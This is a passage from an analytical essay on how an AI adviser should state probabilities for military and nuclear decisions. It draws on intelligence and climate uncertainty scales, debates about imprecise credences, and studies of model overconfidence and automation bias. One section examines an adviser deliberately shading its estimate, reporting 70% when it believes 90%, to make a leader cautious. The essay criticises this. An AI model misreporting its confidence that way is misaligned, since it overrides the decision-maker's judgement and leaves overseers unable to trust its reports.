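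The American scale stops at 99%, so it has no term for 100% certainty that a system has located every enemy weapon. The panel's terms overlap, so anything that is "very likely" is also "likely".

The two scales also give the same words different meanings. A 62% chance is "likely" to an intelligence analyst and "about as likely as not" to a climate scientist. An AI adviser trained on both kinds of report could use "likely" in either sense, and the leader couldn't tell which. Printing the number next to the word removes the ambiguity.

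Both schemes rate the evidence separately from the likelihood. Under ICD 203, an analyst's confidence depends on the logic and evidence behind a judgement, including the quantity and quality of the sources. Analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. The climate panel rates the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement among experts as low, medium or high. It then combines the two ratings into one of five confidence levels.

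The schemes differ most when the evidence is weak. Mastrandrea and colleagues want authors to give a likelihood only if their confidence is high or very high. In the invented case, the evidence about decoys is thin and the experts disagree, so a climate author would write "limited evidence, low agreement" and give no probability. ODNI tells analysts not to "avoid difficult judgments in order to minimize the risk of being wrong", so an intelligence analyst would write "likely", followed by "low confidence" in the next sentence.

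Each rule suits its readers, because the climate panel works in cycles of about seven years and can often wait for better evidence, while a leader may have to decide today. The American rule is better for an AI adviser, provided that the leader hears about the low confidence along with the estimate.

However, a 2019 paper from the National Intelligence University (2024), which the government released five years later, found that American agencies disagreed about how to define confidence levels and that analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default. The paper gives the example of an analyst who says an invasion is "almost certainly" coming tomorrow but has low confidence in that judgement, which is nonsensical.

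This pair is inconsistent because a coherent estimate must equal the average of the values it might take after the next piece of evidence, weighted by their probabilities. If there is a 20% chance that a better source would lower the estimate to 50%, today's estimate can be at most 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 100%, or 90%. An analyst who thinks the evidence could easily change therefore should not say "almost certain". An estimate of 62% has much more room to move, but the leader needs to know whether it rests on a record of 62 successes in 100 real attacks or on guesses about decoys.

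The climate panel has had similar difficulties. *Confident, likely, or both* notes criticism that authors applied the panel's scales inconsistently and that the differences between the scales remain unclear. But the 2010 rules are still in use. In *Background material*, written for a panel workshop in February, Skea, Pichs Madruga and colleagues (2026) cited them as the source for the panel's confidence statements.

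The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, an opinion piece by a former American analyst, argues that seven bands are too many. The analyst has written and edited thousands of assessments and says that a tiny percentage used the ICD 203 framework. He proposes four broader categories. When he asked ChatGPT to use them to judge the chance of a peace deal between Russia and Ukraine, it answered "Possible (30–50%)". Four categories may be easier for a busy person to use, but they lose accuracy, and an AI adviser can produce a number as easily as a word. He also complains that fine distinctions imply more knowledge than anyone has, but a range addresses that problem better than broad categories do.

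### Whether a probability can be a range

An imprecise probability is a range of probabilities, used when the evidence does not single out one number. Philosophers disagree about whether it is ever rational to hold such a range.

James Joyce defended ranges in *A Defense of Imprecise Credences in Inference and Decision Making* (2010). Saying 50% both for a coin you know to be fair and for a coin whose bias is completely unknown hides how much more you know about the first. Joyce represents a person's beliefs as an imaginary committee whose members each have a precise opinion that fits the evidence. The person may assert only what all the members accept. In the invented case, all the members would accept that the defence has at least a 42% chance, but not all of them would accept that it has a 62% chance.

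Defenders of single numbers reply that the two coins differ in how their estimates respond to evidence. After one toss lands heads, the estimate for the fair coin stays at 50%, while Laplace's rule raises the estimate for the unknown coin to 67%. But the rule starts by assuming that every bias is equally plausible, which implies, for example, being 90% sure that the unknown coin's chance of heads is above 10%. Joyce objects that someone who knows nothing about the coin has no grounds for being so specific.

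Adam Elga argued the opposite in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010). His argument works with any suitable pair of bets. Suppose a trial next month will settle whether the sensors can tell the warheads from the decoys, and the adviser's probability that they can is a range from 40% to 80%. Somebody offers two bets, one straight after the other:

1. Win $110 if the sensors fail the trial, and lose $100 if they pass.
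2. Win $110 if the sensors pass the trial, and lose $100 if they fail.

Taking both bets guarantees a profit of $10. But if the chance of passing is 80%, the first bet loses $58 on average, and if it is 40%, the second loses $16 on average. An adviser that is allowed to turn down any bet that looks bad somewhere in its range could turn down both and give up the guaranteed $10. An adviser with a single probability can't make this mistake, because at least one of the bets always looks good. The first is favourable at any probability below about 52%, and the second at any probability above about 48%.

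Governments can make the same mistake with policies. Shelters are worth building if the sensors are poor, and extra interceptors are worth buying if the sensors are good. A leader with a wide enough range could find a reason to reject each proposal in turn, even if accepting both would be better than rejecting both at every level of sensor quality.

One reply is that a sensible person considers both bets together and plans to take at least one. Elga answers that this makes the second choice depend on a bet that is already gone. Someone who refused the first bet would have to accept the second, while someone with the same beliefs who was never offered the first could refuse the second. Defenders of ranges don't find this strange, since people often have reason to stick to a plan they would not have started from scratch.

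Another reply is to keep the range and attribute the problem to the rule for choosing between bets. If the adviser always chose by its best estimate, say 60% for the sensors, it would refuse the first bet, accept the second and avoid the trap. The range would then have no effect on which bets it took, and Elga could fairly ask what the range is for. In advice, it still gives the leader a rough idea of how much further inquiry might change the estimate. But the adviser is not the person who decides, and if it reports only "42% to 80%", a supporter of the defence can quote 80% and an opponent can quote 42%. Including a best estimate with the range makes such selective quoting harder.

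A range also requires judgement, because somebody has to decide which opinions are reasonable enough to include. If the adviser included every possible opinion about the sensors, even those arbitrarily close to certainty, its range would be 0% to 100%, and no number of trials would narrow it.

Experiments suggest that giving a range makes an adviser look less unsure than advisers may fear. In 2018 Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons reported 11 studies in which 4,806 people received advice about uncertain events. People thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of advisers who gave ranges or probabilities. In 2020 Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues reported five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. Giving a numerical range around a figure, such as the number of unemployed people, reduced trust in the figure only slightly, while saying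 in words that it was uncertain reduced trust more. These results suggest that "between 40% and 80%" is a safer way to admit doubt than "this is very uncertain", but they may not hold for a leader in a crisis, because the participants were ordinary readers with little at stake.

### Conditions and refusals

The estimate "90% if the sensors see what we assume" may be the best-supported number in the case, because it describes conditions close to those in the tests. It is also the easiest to misuse, because a leader who forgets the condition will remember only the 90%, when the adviser's overall estimate is 62%.

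Both official schemes guard against this. ODNI requires analysts to state any assumption that is "the linchpin of an argument" and to explain what follows if it is wrong. Mastrandrea and colleagues recommend judging causes and effects separately, since a cause may be doubtful even if its effect would be nearly certain to follow. For the missile defence, this means giving three numbers instead of one: the 60% chance that the sensors can cope, the 90% chance of success if they can, and the 20% chance if they can't.

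Some people would prefer the adviser not to answer. James Mattis, the general who later became defence secretary, wrote in 2008 that it was "not scientifically possible to accurately predict the outcome" of a military action. Friedman replies that if this ruled out any estimate, nobody could say that one plan had a better chance than another, and debating them would be pointless. A leader who orders the operation is betting that its chance of success is high enough, whether or not anyone has written that chance down. If the adviser gives no estimate, the leader must form one, perhaps from a briefing by someone who favours the plan.

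A refusal also withholds what the adviser knows. Even if the adviser had no idea whether the sensors could cope, it could still say that its estimate must lie between 20% and 90%, because those are its answers for the worst and best cases. That range would be enough to reject a claim of 99%.

An adviser that refuses to give an estimate should say so rather than answer 50%. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change forbids using "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge, because readers would take it for a finding. An adviser should refuse only when the leader has not yet said what would count as success.

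### Whether an AI's wording matches its uncertainty

A language model might give a different answer each time somebody repeats a question, which suggests that it is unsure, yet state each answer as fact. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) measured this mismatch between uncertainty and wording in 16 models on 10 sets of questions.

They split each response into separate assertions. For every assertion, another model scored how decisive the wording sounded, from 0 to 1. To estimate the first model's own confidence, they had it answer the question 20 more times and counted how often the new answers supported the assertion. The score for a response with N assertions is

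faithfulness = 1 − (1/N) × Σ |decisivenessₙ − confidenceₙ|

Suppose an adviser writes "the defence will stop all five missiles", which has a decisiveness of 1, but only 12 of its 20 repeated answers agree. Its confidence is 0.6, which is 0.4 below its decisiveness, so it scores 1 − 0.4, or 0.6. If it had written "the defence will probably stop all five", with a decisiveness of 0.65, it would have scored 0.95.

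The models did this poorly without instructions, and asking them to express uncertainty helped only a little. Some methods that train or prompt models to match their confidence to their accuracy made the wording less faithful. Telling the models to reflect on their confidence worked better, improving faithfulness by up to 61%. Human judges preferred the resulting answers to those from a simple request for uncertainty 83% of the time. The tested models, such as GPT-4o-Mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are now well behind the best, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems. An adviser's developers could run the same test on a newer model.

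An adviser could pass this test and still give a wrong estimate. If a model relies on the same false assumption in all 20 answers, the answers will agree perfectly, much as the malicious code kept passing its tests on the same inaccurate copy. The test also relies on a machine to rate tone, and its ratings correlated with people's at only about 0.67. If an adviser states a number, people have less to infer from its tone, and a developer can check the number directly against the model's repeated answers.

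### A model statement

For the invented case, a complete answer might read as follows.

> The defence has about a 60% chance of stopping all five missiles and about a 40% chance of letting at least one through. Reasonable readings of the evidence put the chance of success between 40% and 80%. Engineers have tested the interceptors and sensors separately, against single targets with simple decoys. Nobody has tested the whole defence against five missiles at once, or any part of it against decoys like the neighbour's. The estimate depends most on whether the sensors can tell the neighbour's warheads from its decoys, and there is about a 60% chance that they can. If they can, the chance of stopping all five is about 90%; if they can't, it is about 20%, though that second figure is mostly judgement. A successful trial against realistic decoys would raise the estimate towards 90%, and a failed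 one would lower it towards 20%. More tests against simple decoys would hardly change it. The estimate applies to the defence as it is today and to an attack by five missiles.

The statement opens with a number because of the Bay of Pigs and because Friedman and colleagues found that verbal categories made forecasts less accurate. It also gives the chance of failure because people react differently to a 10% chance of dying than to a 90% chance of surviving, which is why Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest reporting both. Joyce's argument supports giving a range, and Elga's supports adding a best estimate.

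The second paragraph serves as a confidence level. "Low confidence" would be shorter, but the National Intelligence University found that readers struggled to understand such labels, and a leader can question a list of missing tests more easily than a label. ODNI's rule about linchpin assumptions and the bin Laden debate both support the third paragraph. In that debate, the advisers' percentages gave Obama little idea of why their estimates differed.

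The last paragraph follows another ODNI rule, that analysts should identify what would change a judgement. It also ties the estimate to one version of the plan, whereas "fair chance" was not tied to a version when the CIA changed its landing site. The experiments by Friedman and colleagues give some reason to expect that a leader who sees the number will be more willing to wait for the trial. But they compared numbers with words in short scenarios, and a leader may read a four-paragraph answer differently, or read only its first line. The first line therefore has to be safe to quote alone, so it should say "about 60%" rather than "90% if the sensors see what we assume".

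## Whether to report a best estimate or a cautious one

Whether a leader should act depends on the probability of success and on how much the country would gain from success and lose from failure. If the country could lose several cities, an AI adviser's developers may want it to build some caution into its estimate by saying 70% when it believes 90%.

### How sure a leader has to be

Take an operation that can only succeed or fail. Let B be the gain if it succeeds and L the loss if it fails, both compared with doing nothing. If the chance of success is p, the expected gain from acting is pB − (1 − p)L, which is positive only if

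p > L/(L + B)

Medicine has a version of this rule for deciding whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) write it as 1/(1 + B/H), which is the same formula with the loss written as H, the harm of treating a healthy person. They add that few doctors use it because its thresholds have seemed implausibly far from the ones doctors act on.

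Only the ratio of loss to gain matters.

| Loss from failure, as a multiple of the gain from success | Chance of success must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 80% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 99 | 99% |
| 999 | 99.9% |

If the loss from a failed strike is 99 times the gain from a successful one, the leader needs a chance of success above 99% to justify ordering it. An adviser that assigns a 20% chance to its simulation being unsound can't honestly report a figure that high. If the simulated strike succeeded in every run, and the real strike had even odds of working when the simulation is unsound, the overall chance of success would be only 90%. To get above 99%, the adviser would have to reduce its doubt about the simulation from 20% to less than 2%.

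The threshold also depends on what will happen if the leader does nothing. Glaser and Fetter (2016), in *Should the United States Reject MAD?*, distinguish a leader who could stay at peace from one who believes that the enemy may be about to launch a massive nuclear attack. In invented units, let peace be worth 0, a successful strike +1, a failed strike −99 and an enemy first strike −150. A leader who sees no risk of attack needs a 99% chance of success to justify striking. If the leader thinks there is a 20% chance that the enemy will attack, doing nothing is worth −30. Compared with doing nothing, a successful strike would then gain 31 and a failed one would lose 69, so the threshold falls to 69%.

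An estimate of 90% would now be high enough, although nothing about the strike has improved. Nobody can test the 20% estimate either, and a false alarm like the one Petrov caught in 1983 could raise it within minutes. Glaser and Fetter warn that two states could fight an all-out war that both would prefer to avoid. They suggest communicating better in crises and being ready to back down in some of them.

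### How much success is enough

The formula treats success as all or nothing. This fits the academic view that any surviving weapons would make victory meaningless, but supporters of damage limitation think success comes in degrees. Which view a leader holds can change which plan an adviser should recommend. Suppose plan A has a 90% chance of destroying all of an enemy's weapons and a 10% chance of leaving 100, while plan B is certain to leave exactly two. A leader who cares only about complete success should prefer plan A, because plan B never achieves it. A leader who wants to minimize the average number of surviving weapons should prefer plan B, because plan A leaves ten on average.

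An adviser that reports only the chance of complete success, 90% for one plan and 0% for the other, favors the first plan without telling the leader. It could instead give, for each plan, the separate chances that no weapons survive, that at most five survive, and that at most 100 survive.

McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, made the case against partial success in 1969, writing that real leaders would regard a decision that brought "even one hydrogen bomb on one city" of their own country as a "catastrophic blunder". Glaser and Fetter quote him and largely agree, but they think his point explains what deters a leader from starting a war, and that limiting the damage once a war is coming is a separate matter. They criticise an American defence secretary who wrote in the 1960s that the Soviet Union would "lose their deterrent" if the United States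 could cut its own deaths from 120 million to between 10 and 40 million. It is hard to think of anything a president would do at the risk of 10 million deaths but not at the risk of 120 million, even though a war that killed 120 million people would plainly be much worse.

It is hard to agree on how much worse. The best-known Cold War threshold came from Robert McNamara, who defined "assured destruction" as killing 20% to 25% of the Soviet population and destroying half of its industry. Glaser and Fetter note that this threshold mostly reflected the point at which extra warheads added little destruction, and did not come from a study of how much damage Soviet leaders would tolerate. Their own range for the United States starts much lower, at ten warheads on ten cities.

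In *The Limits of Damage Limitation*, an exchange of letters by Green, Long and colleagues (2017), the political scientist Matthew Kroenig objects to setting any threshold, since a president would always want to save as many people as possible. Glaser and Fetter reply that the survivors might face famine and disease in a country that no longer functions. They also think building the forces needed to limit damage would make war more likely. To use invented figures, a war with a 1% chance of killing 100 million people has an expected toll of one million. Forces that cut the deaths to 80 million would save lives on average only if the chance of war stayed below 1.25%. Nobody can measure a change that small, and Glaser and Fetter accept that analysts can reasonably disagree about such effects.

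Brendan Green and Austin Long add that an uncertain capability can still matter. An enemy may back down in a crisis because it believes its opponent has some chance of limiting the retaliation and might gamble on that chance. Glaser and Fetter accept this, though they expect doubts about the capability to weaken the effect. If Green and Long are right, an adviser's estimate could affect a crisis even if the leader never orders a strike.

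### Whether a lead in AI could remove the doubt

Pimpale argues that cost, rather than any law of physics, has kept a disarming strike out of reach. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, a country can't afford to defend itself against the missiles that survive its strike. Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten, mainly by automating engineering and office work. If interceptors cost $100,000 and the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the advantage would reverse, because each missile the rival added would cost it more than the leading country would spend to counter it. The rival could propose a treaty, but the leading country would have little reason to sign.

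Lalwani and Winter-Levy discussed the general argument with 80,000 Hours in March, three months before Pimpale's article, saying that doubt would restrain a leader even if the technology seemed to work. Winter-Levy expects states to take much longer to test a breakthrough and revise their military doctrine than to make the breakthrough. He also thinks that leaders can picture a nuclear war far more clearly than life after a rival wins the race to advanced AI, so they would worry more about a failed strike than about losing the race.

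Cheaper hardware would remove some of the doubt. A country with ten times as many interceptors could tolerate more failures, but not a fault that all of them share. A richer attacker still can't rehearse the strike. If these problems keep the estimate near 90%, Lalwani and Winter-Levy are right about a peacetime leader who needs 99%. Their argument is weaker in a crisis, when the leader's threshold may have fallen to 69%, and doubt can't restrain a leader who is never told about it.

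### The dispute between Rudner and Jeffrey

Developers who fear a nuclear war might therefore train an adviser to exaggerate its doubts. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, the philosopher Rudner (1953) gives the best-known argument for letting the stakes influence a scientific conclusion. His premise is that scientists accept and reject hypotheses. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should demand more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

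Rudner wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had demanded for the claim that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. He also wondered why they thought it high enough, and whether they had consciously framed the question that way.

This argument applies directly to an adviser that may answer only yes or no, because it needs a threshold and can't choose one without weighing how bad each kind of error would be. An adviser that gives a probability doesn't have to choose a threshold, and Richard Jeffrey thought that scientists should give probabilities too. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), he imagines a batch of polio vaccine that is probably free of live virus. A physician wants to give it to a child and a veterinarian wants to give it to a pet monkey. The probability may be high enough for the monkey but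 too low for the child. If the scientist announces that the vaccine is safe, the physician may take too great a risk, and if the scientist rejects it, the veterinarian loses a useful vaccine. Always applying the strictest standard doesn't solve this, because it gives the wrong answer for everybody with less at stake. Jeffrey's solution is to give both of them the same probability and let each decide whether it is high enough, given the harm an error would do.

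Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who says the probability is 90% has accepted the hypothesis that it is 90%, and so has judged the evidence for that number to be strong enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view and admitted that those difficulties might be fatal to it.

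Rudner's point partly applies to an AI adviser, which eventually has to stop analysing and give a number. Because the stakes are higher, it should check its assumptions for longer before estimating the odds of a nuclear strike than before estimating a truck's delivery date. But the extra checking may raise the estimate as easily as lower it.

The form of an answer can also force an adviser to make a value judgement. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but defends his conclusion for people who advise governments, partly because of how they must report their results. An adviser restricted to the American intelligence scale, for example, has to call an 80% chance either "likely" or "very likely". The evidence doesn't settle which, so the adviser has to consider which misunderstanding would be worse. Giving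 the number avoids most of this problem.

Jeffrey also discussed a more extreme form of caution, the statistician Abraham Wald's minimax rule, which chooses the action whose worst outcome is least bad. Jeffrey objected that this treats nature as an intelligent opponent trying to do as much harm as possible. In a war there is such an opponent, so an adviser should expect the enemy to choose decoys that exploit the weaknesses it knows about in the defence. But this belongs in the best estimate, because it is a fact about the enemy. Lowering the estimate further for safety would treat the weather and the interceptors' wiring as if they were also trying to do harm.

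### Whether language models keep the two jobs apart

Jeffrey's division of labour requires an adviser whose probabilities don't change with the stakes. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested whether language models meet this requirement by letting them answer or skip exam questions. A correct answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost λ points, and a skipped question scored zero. A model should therefore answer only if it is at least λ/(1 + λ) sure.

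As the penalty for a wrong answer rose from 0.1 to 100 points, the models' stated confidence barely changed, as Jeffrey would have wanted. But they also kept answering almost every question, even when the penalty was 100 times the reward for a right answer. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

The researchers then applied the threshold themselves, using each model's stated confidence. On the hardest questions, with penalties of 10 or more, this improved the average scores of all ten models. But all ten still scored below zero, the score for skipping every question, mainly because most of them were badly overconfident. GPT-4.1-mini stated an average confidence of 91%, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 84 percentage points. Newer models may do better, but leaving the decision to someone else can't make up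 for an inaccurate probability.

### An adviser that says 70% when it believes 90%

Shading an estimate means reporting a lower number than the adviser believes, so correcting for overconfidence isn't shading. If an adviser's 90% estimates come true only 70% of the time on questions that people can check, and there is reason to expect the same error here, then 70% is its best estimate and it should say so.

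Suppose a leader would lose four times as much from failure as they would gain from success, and so needs a chance of success above 80% to go ahead. If the adviser's best estimate is 90%, the operation has an expected gain of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4, or 0.5. If the adviser cautiously reports 70% instead, the operation appears to have an expected loss of 0.5, and the leader turns it down. The leader had already allowed for the harm of failure by requiring 80%, and the adviser has allowed for it again. A leader who needed 60% would have gone ahead on either number, and one who needed 99% would have refused on either, so the cautious estimate changes the decision only when the adviser overrules the leader's own judgement of how bad failure would be.

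When a decision is near the threshold for acting, a small change in confidence can have a large effect on it. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports that a modest drop in language models' overconfidence greatly reduced the number of risky decisions they made, because the models were averse to risk. An adviser that shaded its estimates would have similar influence over a hesitant leader, without the leader knowing.

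If the leader finds out about the shading, they can add 20 points and read 70% as 90%. This works if the adviser always subtracts exactly 20 points, and the shading then achieves nothing. But an adviser that shades only when the stakes are high will sometimes give 70% as its best estimate, and the leader will then act on 90%. A leader who thinks half the answers are shaded, but can't tell which, might read every 70% as 80% and be wrong by 10 points each time. If developers notice the correction and make the adviser say 50%, the leader could add 40, and after a few such rounds nobody could tell what either number meant.

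Other people would read the same report without knowing about the shading. A general who takes 70% literally and a minister who corrects it to 90% would disagree about the operation despite having the same evidence and adviser. An examiner could detect shading on ordinary questions by finding that 90% of the events given 70% happened, but this check is impossible for untestable operations, where the temptation to shade is greatest, because they have no outcomes to compare with the estimates.

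### The harm of false doubt

Shading also assumes that a lower number is safer, which is plausible for a disarming strike but can be wrong for a defence. Suppose a leader is sure that a neighbour is about to fire a single nuclear missile, and the adviser believes the country's missile defence has a 90% chance of stopping it. In invented units, the leader expects to lose 100 if the missile gets through and 20 by attacking the neighbour first. The expected loss from waiting is 10, so the leader should wait. If the adviser says 70% instead, the expected loss from waiting seems to be 30, and the leader attacks.

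The same estimate may also reach officers who are planning a disarming strike and counting on the defence to stop any missiles that survive. For them, a lower estimate is a reason not to strike. The leader and the officers are like Jeffrey's physician and veterinarian, except that here no single adjustment would be cautious for both, because raising the estimate would encourage the officers and lowering it would frighten the leader.

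False doubt about a country's own second-strike capability could do similar harm. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that states worried about their nuclear forces may move launchers faster or let lower-ranking officers order a launch, and that both make accidents more likely. Pimpale expects that governments that merely believe AI threatens their deterrent will have reasons to build more weapons, allow less time to decide and rely more on launching as soon as they detect an attack. An adviser that understated how many of its own country's submarines would survive, to make its leader careful, could push the leader towards all of these measures.

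## How decision-makers take the adviser's word

An honest, well-worded estimate can still lead to a bad decision if the leader gives it too much or too little weight. Suppose a leader thinks a planned operation has an even chance of success. An AI adviser puts the chance at 90%, and the next day the leader approves the operation. Whether this is a problem depends on why the leader changed their mind.

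### Trust, bias, anchoring and cover

The leader can sensibly adopt the adviser's estimate if, on similar questions, events it rated 90% likely have happened nine times in ten, and if the leader knows nothing that the adviser doesn't.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. The leader would show it by accepting the adviser's word despite a report on their desk, which the adviser never saw, that a vital sensor had failed its last three trials. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, describe two forms, in which people either follow wrong advice or fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. In 2003, errors by the automated systems of Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, also blame an established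 practice of leaving the batteries on their automatic settings.

The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is reliable. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system on the American warship Vincennes correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner in 1988. The crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot the aircraft down, killing all 290 people on board.

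Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to shift toward the first number they hear, even an irrelevant one. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median answer was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. Similarly, a leader whose initial estimate is 50% may move to 70% after hearing the adviser's estimate of 90%, even while dismissing it as absurd.

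The leader may also have decided already and wanted a number to show the cabinet. In that case the adviser only helps justify the decision, and the leader would have decided the same way if the estimate had been 40%, perhaps after asking for the analysis to be run again.

A leader who approves an operation after an AI adviser gives a 90% estimate may be acting on justified trust, automation bias, anchoring or a wish for cover. An observer would see the same approval in each case, but different changes would have prevented it. A record of bad estimates would have weakened justified trust. Hearing the same 90% from a human analyst might have weakened automation bias, but not anchoring. A different number would not have mattered to a leader who wanted cover. Researchers can vary these factors one at a time in an experiment, but nobody can rerun a real decision, so even the leader may not know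 which reason led to the approval.

### Trust that no outcome corrects

Suppose a leader takes an adviser's 90% estimates at face value, but only 60% of them come true. The leader would soon notice this on ordinary questions. If 90% were the true rate and the questions were independent, six or fewer successes in ten would happen only about 1% of the time, so ten outcomes could be enough to cause serious doubt. Operations that nobody has tried have no outcomes to check, so the leader can go on trusting the adviser indefinitely.

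Leaders probably trust the adviser about untestable operations because of its other work. A leader who has received a hundred correct answers about fuel, shipping and the weather gets used to not checking them. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. So an adviser that is excellent at routine questions may leave its users less prepared to doubt it about an untestable operation, where its record is least informative.

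### What officials bring themselves

Leaders and their staffs also have their own opinions about an operation, and the best evidence on how good such opinions are comes from *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025). Friedman collected 63,130 judgments from 1,894 military and civilian national security officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. The officials were studying at four institutions, including the US National War College and the NATO Defense College. They estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true. One statement concerned whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. In most groups, more than 90% of the students took part, so the results don't come only from those keen to volunteer.

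The officials were badly overconfident. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. When they answered 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of them did worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering 50% to everything. They did know something, since the statements they thought more likely were true more often. But 96% of them would have scored better if they had made every judgment less certain.

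The officials also leaned towards believing whatever statement they were shown. Friedman asked some of them for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others for the chance that ISIS had killed more. The two average answers should add up to 100%. Across 280 questions they added up to 110%, and the total was above 100% for 244 of them. If officials judge operations in the same way, a staff that asks "will it work?" will get a more optimistic answer than one that asks "will it fail?". An adviser that states both the chance of success and the chance of failure makes this mistake less likely.

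Some officials, chosen at random, first received two minutes of training, in which they read a short explanation, with a graph, of how overconfident earlier groups had been. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the rest, and 91% of the improvement came from greater caution. Their score was still worse than they would have got by answering 50% every time. Each official took only one survey, so the study can't show whether the effect lasted.

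The study measured quick intuitions, mostly about facts the officials could have looked up at work. A quiz can make anyone seem overconfident if it asks about surprising facts, but Friedman found much the same bias in virtually every subset of his questions, and more of it in forecasts. Professionals may do better when they work carefully. David Mandel and Alan Barnes studied 1,514 forecasts that Canadian intelligence analysts made on the job and found them underconfident. Still, a leader with half an hour to decide will rely largely on intuition.

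Friedman advises officials to treat likely outcomes as closer to 60% than 90%, and to apply the same correction to other people's advice. That correction is reasonable for advice from a colleague whose forecasts have never been scored. But if developers have already corrected an AI adviser's overconfidence, a leader who lowers its 90% to 60% is correcting for it a second time.

An official who is overconfident in their own opinion will tend to overrule an adviser that disagrees, even when the adviser is right. If the adviser agrees, the official may become more confident still, although both opinions may come from the same briefings.

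### Experiments with AI advice

Horowitz and Kahn tested how far people defer to a machine by surveying 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then saw a recommendation, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right.

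People changed their answers 23% of the time. When the advice came from the AI, the rate varied with people's knowledge and experience of AI. It was 20% among those with the least, rose to 25% as knowledge and experience increased, and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

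The advice was right about half the time, so the rates show how readily people changed their answers, not how often the AI misled them. The differences are also modest. A warning label had little effect, as people were less than two percentage points more likely to change their answers when told the AI had "undergone extensive testing and training" than when told it was still being tested.

Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also young and had been to university. The cadets changed their answers a little over half as often. (The paper reports the rates as 6.5% and 11.6% in one place and as 14% and 23% in another, but the ratio is similar.) The cadets paid more attention to testing, changing their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser had been extensively tested and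 4.6% of the time otherwise. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference to them.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the difference, though they say they can't prove it. Skill is another possible explanation. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly. The public identified only 52%, about what they would have got by guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. Timing may also have played a part, because the public took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets took it in 2025.

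A student's thesis experiment came closer to a nuclear decision by putting 113 people in a position like Stanislav Petrov's. They read about five imaginary crises with North Korea, each described by 25 warning indicators, and had under two minutes to estimate the chance of an attack and decide whether to strike first. Two groups also saw a risk assessment they believed an AI had produced from the same indicators. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had attacked. In the fifth, the indicators looked mild, but the supposed AI put the chance of an attack at 67% and recommended a strike.

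| What participants had seen | Share who struck first in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|
| No AI | 8.8% |
| An AI that had been reliable in all four earlier crises | 31.4% |
| An AI that had made one obvious mistake | 9.1% |

Some deference to the reliable AI was reasonable. Laplace's rule of succession gives an adviser that has been right four times out of four an 83% chance of being right again. But the participants could see all the information the AI had supposedly used, and that information did not suggest an attack. The groups were small, so the percentages amount to about 11 people in one group and three or four in each of the others. Most participants had no relevant expertise. The experiment had no human adviser for comparison, so people might have deferred just as much to a confident general.

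Language models add another problem because their explanations are fluent whether or not their answers are right. In 2025 Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported experiments in which people judged how likely a model's answers to test questions were to be correct. People overestimated the model's accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even though the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's uncertainty, people's judgments became more accurate. In the same year Neil Rathi, Dan Jurafsky and Kaitlyn Zhou found that people relied heavily on confidently worded answers in all five languages studied, and that models often worded wrong answers confidently.

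None of these participants was a head of government, and nobody would die if they chose badly. The experiments don't show whether real leaders would check more carefully because so much is at stake, or less carefully because they are tired and frightened.

### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, the American military received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) revealed in September that the intelligence report was false.

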